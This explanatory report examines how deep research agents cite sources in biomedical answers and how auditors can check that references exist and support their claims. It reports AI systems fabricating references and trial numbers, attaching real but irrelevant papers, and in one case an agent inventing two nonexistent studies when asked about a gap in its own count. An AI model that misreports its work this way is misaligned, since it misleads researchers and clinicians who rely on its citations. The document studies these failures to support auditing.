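# Citation faithfulness and uncertainty reporting in deep research agents' biomedical answers

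## How a deep research agent answers a biomedical question, and how its citations go wrong

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans a search, reads many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in February 2025, is among the best known. Google and Perplexity offer their own, and there are several open-source ones. Each combines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model query databases and open web pages.

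*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots with web search by how long they work on a question. A chatbot typically retrieves a few documents once and answers within seconds or a few minutes. An agent searches, reads, revises its queries based on what it finds and searches again, usually for five to thirty minutes. Wong, Ong and colleagues consider this an incremental step rather than a new kind of reasoning.

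The output is also different. It is a sectioned document with references throughout, and it looks much like a review article. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, had several agents write reviews of oculomics, the study of what the eye reveals about the health of the rest of the body. Non-expert readers struggled to tell the best one from a traditionally written review. Experts in the field also generally liked the agent's review, but found that it cited articles that do not exist.

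### From question to report

Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's agent, as a cancer specialist might, to identify emerging biomarkers from 2024 and 2025 that predict response to immunotherapy across cancer types. A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body, such as a protein on a tumor, and immunotherapy turns the patient's own immune system against the cancer. The agent asked which cancers and types of biomarker the user meant, and in under eight minutes it produced a table of evidence with references. The researchers checked every citation against the original publication and found them all accurate.

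Commercial products show little of what happens between the question and the answer, but open systems document it. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant that a research group runs on its own computers, in enough detail to trace the immunotherapy question through the system.

The model first plans its work by splitting the question into sub-questions, such as one about proteins on tumor cells and another about the number of mutations in the tumor. Munin stores these in a list, marks each one as open, resolved or unresolvable, and can add more when it finds something new in a paper.

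The agent then searches and collects roughly 100 candidate papers. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes the standard setup, in which a search returns a title, a URL and a snippet for each result, and the agent must fetch the page with a separate request. If it skips that request, it has only a few lines of text to work from.

Munin's model next screens all 100 abstracts in one batch and picks 25 to 30 papers to read in full. For each finding, it writes a note with fixed fields: the claim, its value and unit, a supporting quotation, the reference, and the sub-question the finding belongs to. It makes an outline from the notes, then drafts the report from the outline, section by section. The whole run takes about 35 calls to the model.

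The reference starts out attached to a quotation and has to stay attached as the agent turns the quotation into a note, the note into a paragraph, and the paragraph into part of a finished document. Fischer and colleagues think information is lost at each of these three steps, so Munin drafts from the original quotations, not paraphrases.

Many systems add further handovers by dividing the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles: a searcher condenses the retrieved pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In the system described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader models extract snippets with bracketed source numbers, an aggregator merges the snippets into a mini-report for each task, and a writer works from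 the mini-reports. A sentence in the final report may therefore be based on text that two other models have already processed.

Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. At each handover a model has two jobs, restating the content correctly and carrying every relevant citation along, and it can manage one without the other. It may merge findings from two papers into a perfectly accurate sentence and keep only one of the two references. In one system they examined, the final report sometimes cited the internal ID numbers of notes, which lead a reader nowhere. (A later section gives the error rates for each stage.)

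### What an identifier points to

Biomedical reports often cite sources by identifier, a code that points to a record. The most common is the PMID, a number that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each article in PubMed, its index of the biomedical literature. According to CSULB's *What is PMID?*, a university library help page, a PMID never changes and is never reused for another article.

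A DOI does a similar job for publications of every kind. It consists of a prefix for the organization that registered it, a slash, and a suffix chosen by that organization. According to the International DOI Foundation's *Introduction* (2015), a DOI names an object, not its location, so it stays the same when a publisher moves an article, and the system looks up the new address. This lookup is called "resolving" the identifier.

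Clinical trials have NCT numbers, which are the letters NCT followed by eight digits, as in NCT00000419. Each study receives its number when it is registered (ClinicalTrials.gov *Glossary Terms*, 2023). The number therefore identifies a study, not an article about it, and a registered study may have no results yet.

Nobody can tell whether a PMID or DOI is the right one just by looking at it. A PMID is only a number, and a wrong one will usually belong to another real article. Fischer and colleagues point out that an invented DOI has the same publisher-prefixed form as a genuine one. They worry most about an invented DOI that happens to resolve. The agent then reads the wrong paper, quotes it accurately and reports the result, and none of their system's checks detects the error.

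Even a correct PMID leads to a record of the article, not its full text. The record lists the title, authors and journal, usually includes an abstract, and links to any published corrections or retraction notices. The publisher supplies the abstract, and the National Library of Medicine does not write one if it is missing. The full text is on the publisher's site, often behind a paywall, or in the free archive PubMed Central, which gives each article a separate identifier, the PMCID.

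An abstract gives a paper's main result. The side-effect tables, the subgroup figures and the account of what went wrong in the study are mostly in the body, and an agent that has read only the abstract has no basis for citing the paper on any of them. The reference in the report looks the same whether the agent read the whole paper or only the abstract. Fischer and colleagues therefore label each citation to show whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or a snippet. They argue that a report "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work if the agent saw only the abstracts of 70 of them.

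### Six ways to fail

The crudest citation failure is a fabricated reference to a paper, trial or page that does not exist. The oculomics reviews contained several, some credited to real researchers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tests models on unsolved biomedical questions, with ten database tools and up to ten rounds of searching. One model supplied trial numbers "based on training knowledge" that matched no registered trial.

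A reference can also point to a real paper but contain wrong details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, shows a reference that has the correct title, venue and DOI of a real paper but lists as authors three well-known scholars who did not write it. The DOI leads to the right paper, but a reader who searches by author may conclude that the paper doesn't exist. The audit counts such references as hallucinated, so its totals are not comparable with those of an audit that checks only whether the paper exists.

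A wrong-paper citation correctly identifies a real source, but that source does not support the claim. Jeong's examples include an environmental chemistry paper cited for a statement about myeloma, a blood cancer. Partial support is harder to spot because the source is on the right subject. For example, a report might state that a drug works in patients generally and cite a trial that enrolled only adults under 65.

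Some claims have no citation. The experts who read the oculomics reviews found such claims in several sections, more often toward the end of the longer ones.

The last failure cannot be found by checking references one at a time. An agent can cite only real papers and describe each one correctly, yet still choose them one-sidedly. Ong and colleagues noticed a bias toward mainstream, commonly cited ideas, and they suspected a further bias toward open-access work because the tools could not get past paywalls. Screening, as in Munin, can also make the selection one-sided. If the screener keeps an irrelevant paper, the agent reads it unnecessarily, and the log shows this. If the screener discards a relevant paper, its finding is missing from the report, and the user cannot tell that the finding exists. Suppose the screener discarded the studies in which a biomarker failed to predict response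 to immunotherapy. The report would then describe a consensus, even though every citation was accurate. Fischer and colleagues tuned Munin to err toward keeping papers, and it logs a reason for each one it drops.

### A true claim with the wrong paper attached

Jeong opens with a case quoted from the audit. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy "remained ~91% against symptomatic COVID-19" and cited PMID 34407296. That PMID belongs to a real, indexed article, but the article is an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. A human annotator without clinical expertise, who read the title and abstract and did not see the AI judges' verdicts, also marked the citation as wrong.

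The figure is about right. *COVID-19 Vaccines in Children*, a review, reports that the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine had an efficacy of 91.3% through six months of follow-up (95% confidence interval, 89.0 to 93.2). The model also named the correct trial in its prose, and its only error was in the citation attached to the claim.

Readers can easily miss this error. Someone who knows the vaccine trials will agree with the sentence and have no reason to click the citation, while someone who doesn't may click, see that PubMed has opened a genuine article, and stop there. Jeong hypothesizes that this makes a wrong-paper citation more hazardous than an obvious fabrication, but did not measure readers' trust.

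A claim can also be false when its citation is faithful. One error in the oculomics reviews was a statement that no AI medical device for oculomics had received regulatory approval. If the agent had found this in an older article that was correct when published, and had cited that article, the citation would have been faithful but the claim still false. The same problem arises when a report exactly quotes a retracted trial. Checking a report's facts is therefore a separate task from checking its citations.

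### Three questions for an auditor

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual paper on AI and health misinformation, Peng and Feng (2026) distinguish three questions a reader might have about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim it is attached to, and whether it is good enough evidence for this reader and the decision at hand. They argue that readers can often answer only the first question from citations as interfaces usually display them, and not always reliably.

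Nobody has yet tested the larger framework that Peng and Feng build around these questions, but separating them is still useful in an audit because each needs different evidence. A database lookup can establish whether a cited source exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires its text, and sometimes the full text. Whether the source is adequate depends on the study's design, date and population, and on who is asking.

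The vaccine citation passes the first test but fails the second. Replacing the PMID with that of the actual trial report would fix the second failure, but the citation would still fail the third test, because the user asked about long-term safety and the trial figure measures efficacy over six months. The figure also covers only participants with no evidence of earlier infection, and according to the review, the study predates the Delta and Omicron variants. It is good evidence for a history of the first vaccine trials but close to useless for someone deciding whether to get a booster today.

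An auditor who only works down the reference list will miss two of the failures. A claim with no citation is not on the list, so the auditor has to start from the claims. A one-sided selection of studies can pass the first two tests at every entry, so the auditor also has to ask which studies are missing.

The kinds of citation error have changed within a few years. In 2023, chat models commonly answered without search and often invented their references; Walters and Wilder published an audit of ChatGPT's fabricated and faulty citations that year. A model without search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by producing something plausible, whether or not the paper exists. Search gives the model real records to copy from. Fischer and colleagues cite a comparison by the developers of OpenScholar, which retrieves papers before it answers. On biomedical questions, a leading model without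 retrieval fabricated most of the papers it cited, and OpenScholar did not. In Jeong's audit of tool-using models, fewer than 1% of identifiers failed to resolve, and citations to the wrong paper were far more common. Some commercial agents, however, still invent many references.

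## Checking that the cited papers exist

A few database searches are usually enough to show that a reference is fabricated, so this check takes the least work of any on a report. But an auditor can easily get it wrong, because a lookup can fail even when the paper exists. The database may be busy, the publisher may block automated visitors, or the report may misspell the title.

### The lookup, step by step

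The auditor first extracts every reference in the list at the end of the report, plus any PMIDs, trial numbers and links that appear only in the text. A short script can do most of the extraction, since trial numbers begin with NCT and links with http. A long report may cite one paper ten times, so the auditor should decide beforehand whether to count papers or mentions.

The auditor then looks up PMIDs in PubMed, NCT numbers in ClinicalTrials.gov, and DOIs in Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers and keeps each work's title, authors and date. If a record exists, the auditor compares its title, authors, journal and year with the details in the report.

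*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar workflow for medical journals and keeps this comparison separate from the first lookup. The separation matters most for PMIDs because a wrong one usually still leads to a real article, as in the vaccine example. If the model had given the vaccine trial's title beside that PMID, the comparison would have exposed the mismatch, and a title search would have led to the right paper. When the model gives only a PMID, the auditor has nothing to compare, so any number that belongs to an article passes.

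When an identifier is missing, fails or opens the wrong record, the auditor searches for the title in several databases, because each has gaps. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checked the references in AI advice to parents of children having surgery by searching PubMed first, then Crossref, Google Scholar and CNKI, a large Chinese database. An article in a Chinese journal might appear only in CNKI.

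If no search finds the reference, Jung and colleagues advise reviewing it manually before calling it fabricated. Automated tools can miss books, guidelines, websites and reports published outside journals, and biomedical answers cite many of these.

The auditor also needs a rule for references that are partly right. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) corrected small errors in titles, authors or DOIs whenever they could find the intended paper. They counted a reference as fabricated only when DOI and title searches both failed. Reviewers can disagree even with written rules. Kang and colleagues had two reviewers sort 157 references into five categories, from verifiable to fabricated, and the two initially disagreed on 30 of them.

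### When the lookup itself fails

Jeong audited the citations of three openly available models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, but the first script inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold. Public databases refuse requests from a program that sends too many in a given time, and the script recorded these refusals as missing papers.

The corrected script distinguishes three outcomes: the lookup finds a record, the database returns an empty one, or the lookup fails for a temporary reason such as a rate limit. Only an empty record counts as a fabrication, and the script retries temporary failures. The rate is then:

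fabrication rate = absent ÷ (found + absent)

The fabrication rate excludes lookups that keep failing. Suppose a script checks 1,000 identifiers and finds 913, gets empty records for 7, and is blocked by the rate limit on the other 80. Counting both the empty records and the blocked lookups as fabrications gives a rate of 8.7%. Excluding the 80 blocked lookups gives 7 in 920, or 0.8%.

After the correction, about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) were fabricated. The share of identifiers that existed was 99.6% for Qwen3.6 and 99.8% for DeepSeek-V4, but only 84.7% for GLM-5.1 (95% confidence interval, 78.2 to 89.5). Most of GLM-5.1's fabricated identifiers were trial numbers supplied from memory. The overall fabrication rate is still low because GLM-5.1 cited so little. The published rates imply that it contributed only about 150 of the citations but roughly two thirds of the fabrications.

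Made-up trial numbers may also be easier to detect. NCT numbers have eight digits, which allow a hundred million combinations, far more than there are registered trials, so an invented one will usually match nothing. Some invented PMIDs probably matched real articles and passed Jeong's existence check. They would then have been counted among the wrong-paper citations, which made up about 16% of the citations that resolved.

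### Why web links fail more often

Many agents cite web addresses instead of database identifiers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten commercial systems, including two deep research agents, gave in answer to 100 research questions. If a link failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link with an archived copy as stale, since the page had once existed, and a dead link without one as hallucinated.

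By this definition, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. This is only weak evidence that deep research itself leads to fabrication, because the two agents differed so much. Google's agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the pair's total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the search models did. About two thirds of its dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them through a real search. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes combine the addresses of pages they have read into a new, plausible one, but they could not inspect the products to confirm this. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

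In a second test, three models with web search answered expert-written questions from 32 fields, and medicine was one of the weaker fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 17.4% of the time on healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. On healthcare and medicine, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed. The failed links include stale ones as well as invented ones.

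These results aren't directly comparable to Jeong's much lower 0.7%, because the two audits measured different things, on different models and questions. A PubMed search returns a short, permanent number that the model can copy. A web address is longer, its pattern is easy to imitate, and the page behind it can move or disappear.

A PMID with one wrong digit will usually still pass the existence check, whereas a web address with one wrong character will usually be a dead link, which counts as an invention. The auditor still has to search for the title when a link is dead, because the model may have named a real paper and guessed its address.

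Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count blocked pages as dead. Publishers' sites, such as ScienceDirect, often block automated requests. When the researchers opened a sample of the blocked links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, though most still showed a paywall or another barrier. A biomedical auditor who treats blocked pages as missing will therefore mislabel many real journal articles as invented. But gaps in the archive raise the estimate, because a page that existed but was never saved in the Wayback Machine counts as hallucinated.

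Rao and colleagues also released their check as a free tool called urlhealth, which labels each link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave three models the tool and 435 of the expert-written questions, and let the models test and replace their own links before finishing. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

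The tool helps only if the model acts on the result. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. For the three larger models, the status of 10% to 20% of links remained unknown, largely because of paywalls, blocks and timeouts. The results show only that pages open, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live page. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacements supported the claims.

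### Conditions that lead models to invent references

Asking for a long list of references can lead a model to invent some. Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5, with web search available, about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. When they requested ten references at a time, it invented none. They then requested lists of 11, 12, 14 and 22 clinical studies, matching the number included in a published systematic review of each topic. ChatGPT-5 invented ten of these 59 references (17%), all after the 11th place in their list.

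Nine of the ten invented references were among the last eleven entries of the longest list. That list covered a broad, emerging topic, whereas the 14-item list covered an established one and contained no invented references. List length and topic novelty are therefore confounded, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. They suggest that a model starts inventing references when a request exceeds the available evidence. But human reviewers had found 22 suitable studies on the emerging topic, so real papers were available to fill the list. An auditor short of time should start at the end of a long reference list.

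A follow-up question can also prompt fabrications that the original report does not contain. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT's deep research tool search PubMed for studies of AI in dental implant treatment. It gave the number of qualifying studies as 13 but listed only 11, all of them real. When the researchers asked about the other two, it supplied two papers that do not exist, with summaries and reasons for excluding them. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, if a user has questioned the agent about its report, the auditor should check the references in that exchange too.

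Answering from memory is another risk, although the evidence from recent products is indirect. In April 2025, Kang and colleagues asked the free versions of five AI systems ten common questions from parents about hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis, and requested sources. Many of the "references" mentioned a guideline but not the specific document or edition. The last column of the table excludes those, along with a few entries that gave no reference.

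| System | References | Vague guideline mentions | Fabricated | Fabricated share of specific references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 34 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 21 | 5 | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 20 | 13 | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 10 | 4 | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Kang and colleagues report that DeepSeek fabricated 33% of all 39 references, but some of those references didn't name a particular work. Among those that did, the fabrication rate was twice as high. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided fabrication mostly by not naming specific sources.

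OpenEvidence, a medical system built to answer from published literature, fabricated no references. But the researchers compared different products rather than testing one product with and without search, so other differences could explain the gap. Older tests of models without search also suggest that search reduces fabrication. Jung and colleagues cite the 2023 audit by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

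Eight clinicians reviewed all the answers and raised nine severe safety flags, five of them against OpenEvidence, despite its perfect record on references. In one answer, OpenEvidence recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for a mild form of the condition, but European guidelines reserve this treatment for particular cases.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references have also reached the journals that agents search. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, covering 2.47 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

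The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases: PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. dpa-AFX's *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers* (2026) explains that they recorded an error instead if the paper existed but the reference had the wrong details or identifier. A language model helped separate real fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles, and human reviewers then validated the results.

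In an interview with 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*), Topaz called false alarms the hardest technical problem. Only about one reference in 24,000 was flagged, so even a method that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications reported.

Topaz reported 91% accuracy for the final system. If that means 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 exist. The validation did not measure how many fabrications the system missed, as Practical Neurology noted in its report on the audit. The audit also excluded references without PubMed identifiers (PMIDs). An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so this rule probably removed many fabrications before the check began.

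Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz and colleagues think language models are a likely cause, but they had no record of which authors had used one. Deliberate misconduct, changes in what the archive indexes, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, could all have contributed.

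The timing fits the AI explanation only loosely. The rate began to climb in mid-2024, and the researchers point out that a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so that delay alone would put the start of the rise in 2023. For the explanation to hold, scientists must also have adopted the tools gradually. Deep research agents cannot have started the rise, since OpenAI's did not launch until February 2025. The audit is therefore little evidence of how often such agents invent references, and its rates per paper cannot be compared with the rates per citation in the studies of AI systems.

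For an auditor, the more important warning is that published papers themselves contain fabricated references. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so agents can still find and read them. Review articles, which an agent is likely to consult for an overview, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. The fabricated references are also convincing. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and the fabricated ones closely matched the paper's narrow subject.

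Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers from a suspected paper mill and reports that clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite them. Those papers exist, so the analysis is only indirect evidence about invented ones. An agent could still copy a fabricated reference from a review it reads, and the reference would then seem to come from a real search.

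A fabricated title may also produce a hit in the auditor's own title search once a published paper has cited it, because Google Scholar lists some works based only on citations in other papers. A hit should count only if it leads to the paper's own record or text.

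## Checking that each cited source supports its claim

A cited source can exist and still not support the claim, as with the ophthalmology paper cited for the vaccine figure. Finding such errors requires checking each claim against its source. The person or model that does this is usually called the judge. A long report would take a person hours to check, so most published audits use a language model as the judge.

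### From report to verdicts

The auditor first splits the report into individually checkable claims, since a single sentence often contains several. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, presented SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations that uses GPT-4 for this step. In one example, a sentence reported that among people with two copies of a gene variant that can cause iron overload, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women had documented disease. GPT-4 split this into two statements, since a source might contain only one of the figures. A doctor checked 330 statements produced this way and found all of them in the original answers. GPT-4 had missed only six statements.

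Splitting can also produce items that aren't claims. In Jeong's audit, about 11% of the extracted "claims" were fragments of references. The judge had nothing to assess and marked them as unsupported, so Jeong had to extract and judge them again. Reading a sample of the extracted claims before judging any of them can help catch this problem.

Next, the auditor decides which claims need a source. The auditor can use a rule from *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents with automated grading. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete fact, result, number, comparison or attribution, but not if it only introduces a topic, restates the question or sums up claims that already have citations. A claim that needs a citation and has none scores zero.

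That rule is strict, because many uncited claims are true. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had models with web access vote on whether uncited statements in reports by two deep research agents were correct. The models judged 96% of the statements from OpenAI's agent and 92% of those from Google's to be correct. But the audit measures whether a report gives readers a source to check each claim against, and it gives none for these statements.

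The auditor then links each claim to its citations. This is easy when a reference follows every sentence, but ambiguous when one reference ends a whole paragraph. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply such a reference to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Wu and colleagues avoided having to match sources to statements by comparing every statement with every source in the answer and accepting a statement if any one source backed it. This method misses cases where an agent attaches the right paper to the wrong sentence. It also scales poorly, since a report with 40 claims and 30 sources would need 1,200 comparisons. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents should link every key claim to specific supporting evidence, which would remove most of the auditor's guesswork.

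Once the links are in place, the auditor fetches each source, in full text where possible, and judges whether it fully supports, partially supports, or does not support the claim. Full support means the source backs every part of the claim, including the population, the outcome, and the size and direction of the effect. Partial support means it backs only some parts, as when the trial of adults under 65 is cited for a claim about patients generally.

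The judge should split "no support" into two labels, one for sources that don't mention the matter and one for sources that contradict the claim. Wu and colleagues found examples of both in GPT-4's answers. A contradiction is the more serious error because the reader could have learned the opposite from the cited page. The judge should also copy out the passage behind each verdict so that a second person can check it without reading the whole paper.

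### Citation recall and precision

Two rates summarize the verdicts:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ claims that need a source

citation precision = links whose source supports the claim ÷ all claim-to-source links

A link is one pairing of a claim with a source, so a claim with two references counts as two links, and a paper cited for five claims counts as five.

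In a hypothetical report on a new migraine drug, 40 claims need a source, and the cited sources fully support 26 of them, so recall is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. The report has 50 links, and in 35 of them the source supports the claim, so precision is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. The report scores 98% on the existence check because 49 of the 50 links resolve, but that check also passes working links to irrelevant papers.

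Recall doesn't show why 14 claims lacked full support. Suppose six have no citation, five have sources that back only part of the claim, and three cite papers on some other subject. The first group needs sources, the second needs narrower claims, and the third needs different references. An agent could also raise its recall to 26 of 34, or 76%, by deleting the six uncited claims, without improving any citation. And because recall counts all claims equally, an unsupported maximum dose lowers recall by the same amount as an unsupported approval date.

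Precision does not count the six uncited claims. An agent that attached one good reference to each of its ten easiest claims, and none to the other 30, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Precision also depends heavily on how the auditor counts partial support. If six of the 15 failing links in the migraine report back part of their claim, counting them as successes raises precision from 70% to 82%. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* is lenient in this way, accepting a source that contains some of the statement's key points.

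The same claim can count toward one rate and against the other. Suppose the report states that the drug works in both men and women, and cites one trial in each. Together the trials support the whole claim, so it counts toward recall. But each trial alone supports only half of it, so both links fail under a strict rule. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) notes that a common benchmark for research agents checks each citation alone, so it may underrate reports that combine sources. One remedy is to judge the sources together first, then count a link as supporting if its source supplies a part that the claim needs.

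Neither rate measures whether the sources are reliable, and an answer can be completely faithful to an unreliable web page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore adds a step in which the auditor records whether the source behind each supported statement is credible.

### SourceCheckup and the medical audits since

SourceCheckup was the first large test in medicine of whether cited sources support the claims they are attached to. Peng and Feng place it after several bibliographic audits that looked for fabricated or inaccurate references. Wu and colleagues took 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five systems current in early 2024 answered the questions with sources. Only one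 of the five could search the web.

| System | Links that opened | Statements with a supporting source | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Search almost eliminated dead links, but about 30% of the statements still had no support. Doctors rechecked 110 of these unsupported statements from GPT-4 with search and confirmed that 105 lacked support.

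GPT-4 with search wrote about six statements per answer. If each had failed independently, only about 10% of its answers would have been fully supported, but the last column shows 54%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers. One cause is that it gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, although the prompt explicitly asked for them. At least two thirds of the answers with sources were fully supported. The share of fully supported answers would be a nearly useless measure for deep research reports, because hardly any report with 40 claims would have every claim supported.

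How well the sources supported the answers also depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only around 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues point out that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are open-ended and draw on many kinds of sources. Biomedical research questions are more like the Reddit questions in this respect.

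All five systems are long out of date, and later work has mostly found the errors in different places. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) had models decide whether biomedical claims were true and cite PubMed articles. Models without search gave 335 PMIDs, of which 327 (98%) existed and would have passed an existence check. A judge from a different model family found only three of the 327 relevant to the claim. When a model could search PubMed with its own queries, the relevant share rose to 67%.

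This confirms the earlier suspicion that invented PMIDs usually belong to real papers. The existence check therefore gives the least protection with PMIDs, the identifier that biomedical reports use most. Search helps a lot, but a third of the search agent's citations were still irrelevant, and even a relevant source may not support the claim.

### OpenBioRQ's support audit

Jeong applied the same test to agents that searched over many steps. This part of the OpenBioRQ audit covers 4,649 citations whose identifiers resolved. The main judge, GLM-5.1, read each cited record's title and abstract and rated its support for the claim as full, partial or absent. Claude Opus 4.7, which is unrelated to the three models under test, then judged the citations again.

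| Model | Wrong paper (Opus judge) | Wrong paper (GLM judge) | Partial support (GLM judge) | Full support (GLM judge) | Real citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 7.6% | 13.1% | 45.8% | 41.2% | 3,342 |
| Qwen3.6 | 13.0% | 20.2% | 49.9% | 29.8% | 1,210 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.9% | 56.7% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 97 |
| All | 10.6% | 15.9% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 4,649 |

Jeong emphasizes that 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper, but nearly three times as many only partially supported their claims. Under the GLM judge, citation precision was 37% counting only full support and 84% counting partial support as well. The Opus judge rated only 28.1% of citations as partial support, which implies full support for roughly 60%. The judges thus differed by about five percentage points on wrong papers and by more than 20 on full support. Most of their disagreement concerns how much a source may leave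 out before its support counts as partial.

Some of the partial citations should probably count as failures. Jeong re-judged 25 of them under a stricter rule that rejected sources that addressed a tangential point, studied the wrong population or reported a result in the wrong direction, and ten became failures. If the same share of all partial citations failed, the failure rate would rise to about 25%, though a sample of 25 is too small for a precise estimate.

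The overall error rate also depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations and had the lowest error rate. A plain average of the three models' rates is 30%, but it gives GLM-5.1's 97 citations as much weight as DeepSeek-V4's 3,342. Each model's own rate is more informative than either average. GLM-5.1 was also one of the judges, and it was more lenient than Opus only on its own citations. With so few citations, this could be chance.

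Reading only abstracts might have inflated the failure count, because the evidence for a claim can be in a table that the abstract doesn't mention. Jeong checked 149 citations against the full text and found that 16.1% pointed to the wrong paper, about the same as before. With a sample this small, a difference of several percentage points could still go undetected.

Citations to trial registrations failed more often than citations to articles. In a breakdown by the Opus judge, 20.3% of citations with NCT numbers failed, compared with 13.0% of those with PMIDs. Both figures are above the judge's final overall rate of 10.6%, so the difference between them is more reliable than the figures themselves. Registry records often describe a study that has no results yet, which may be why they so often fail to support claims about a treatment's effects. Citations failed in every medical field, at rates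 from 8% in surgery to 18% in genomics.

Across 879 answers, Jeong found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and passing a separate test of whether the answer rested on real evidence. Most of the answers that cited a wrong paper and still passed also contained a citation that did support its claim. An auditor therefore still needs to check the citations in an answer that looks well founded.

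The worst citations in the study came from the benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model had written as background for the grading criteria. Nearly all of their PMIDs resolved, but in about 74% of roughly 360 citations the paper did not support the claim. The Opus judge reached almost the same figure on a subset of 147. Neither judge read the full texts and no human checked the verdicts, but the rate would still be high even if many of the verdicts were wrong. Jeong avoided using the reference answers as an answer key for citations. Using them that way would penalize an agent for citing the right paper.

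### Correct conclusions without support

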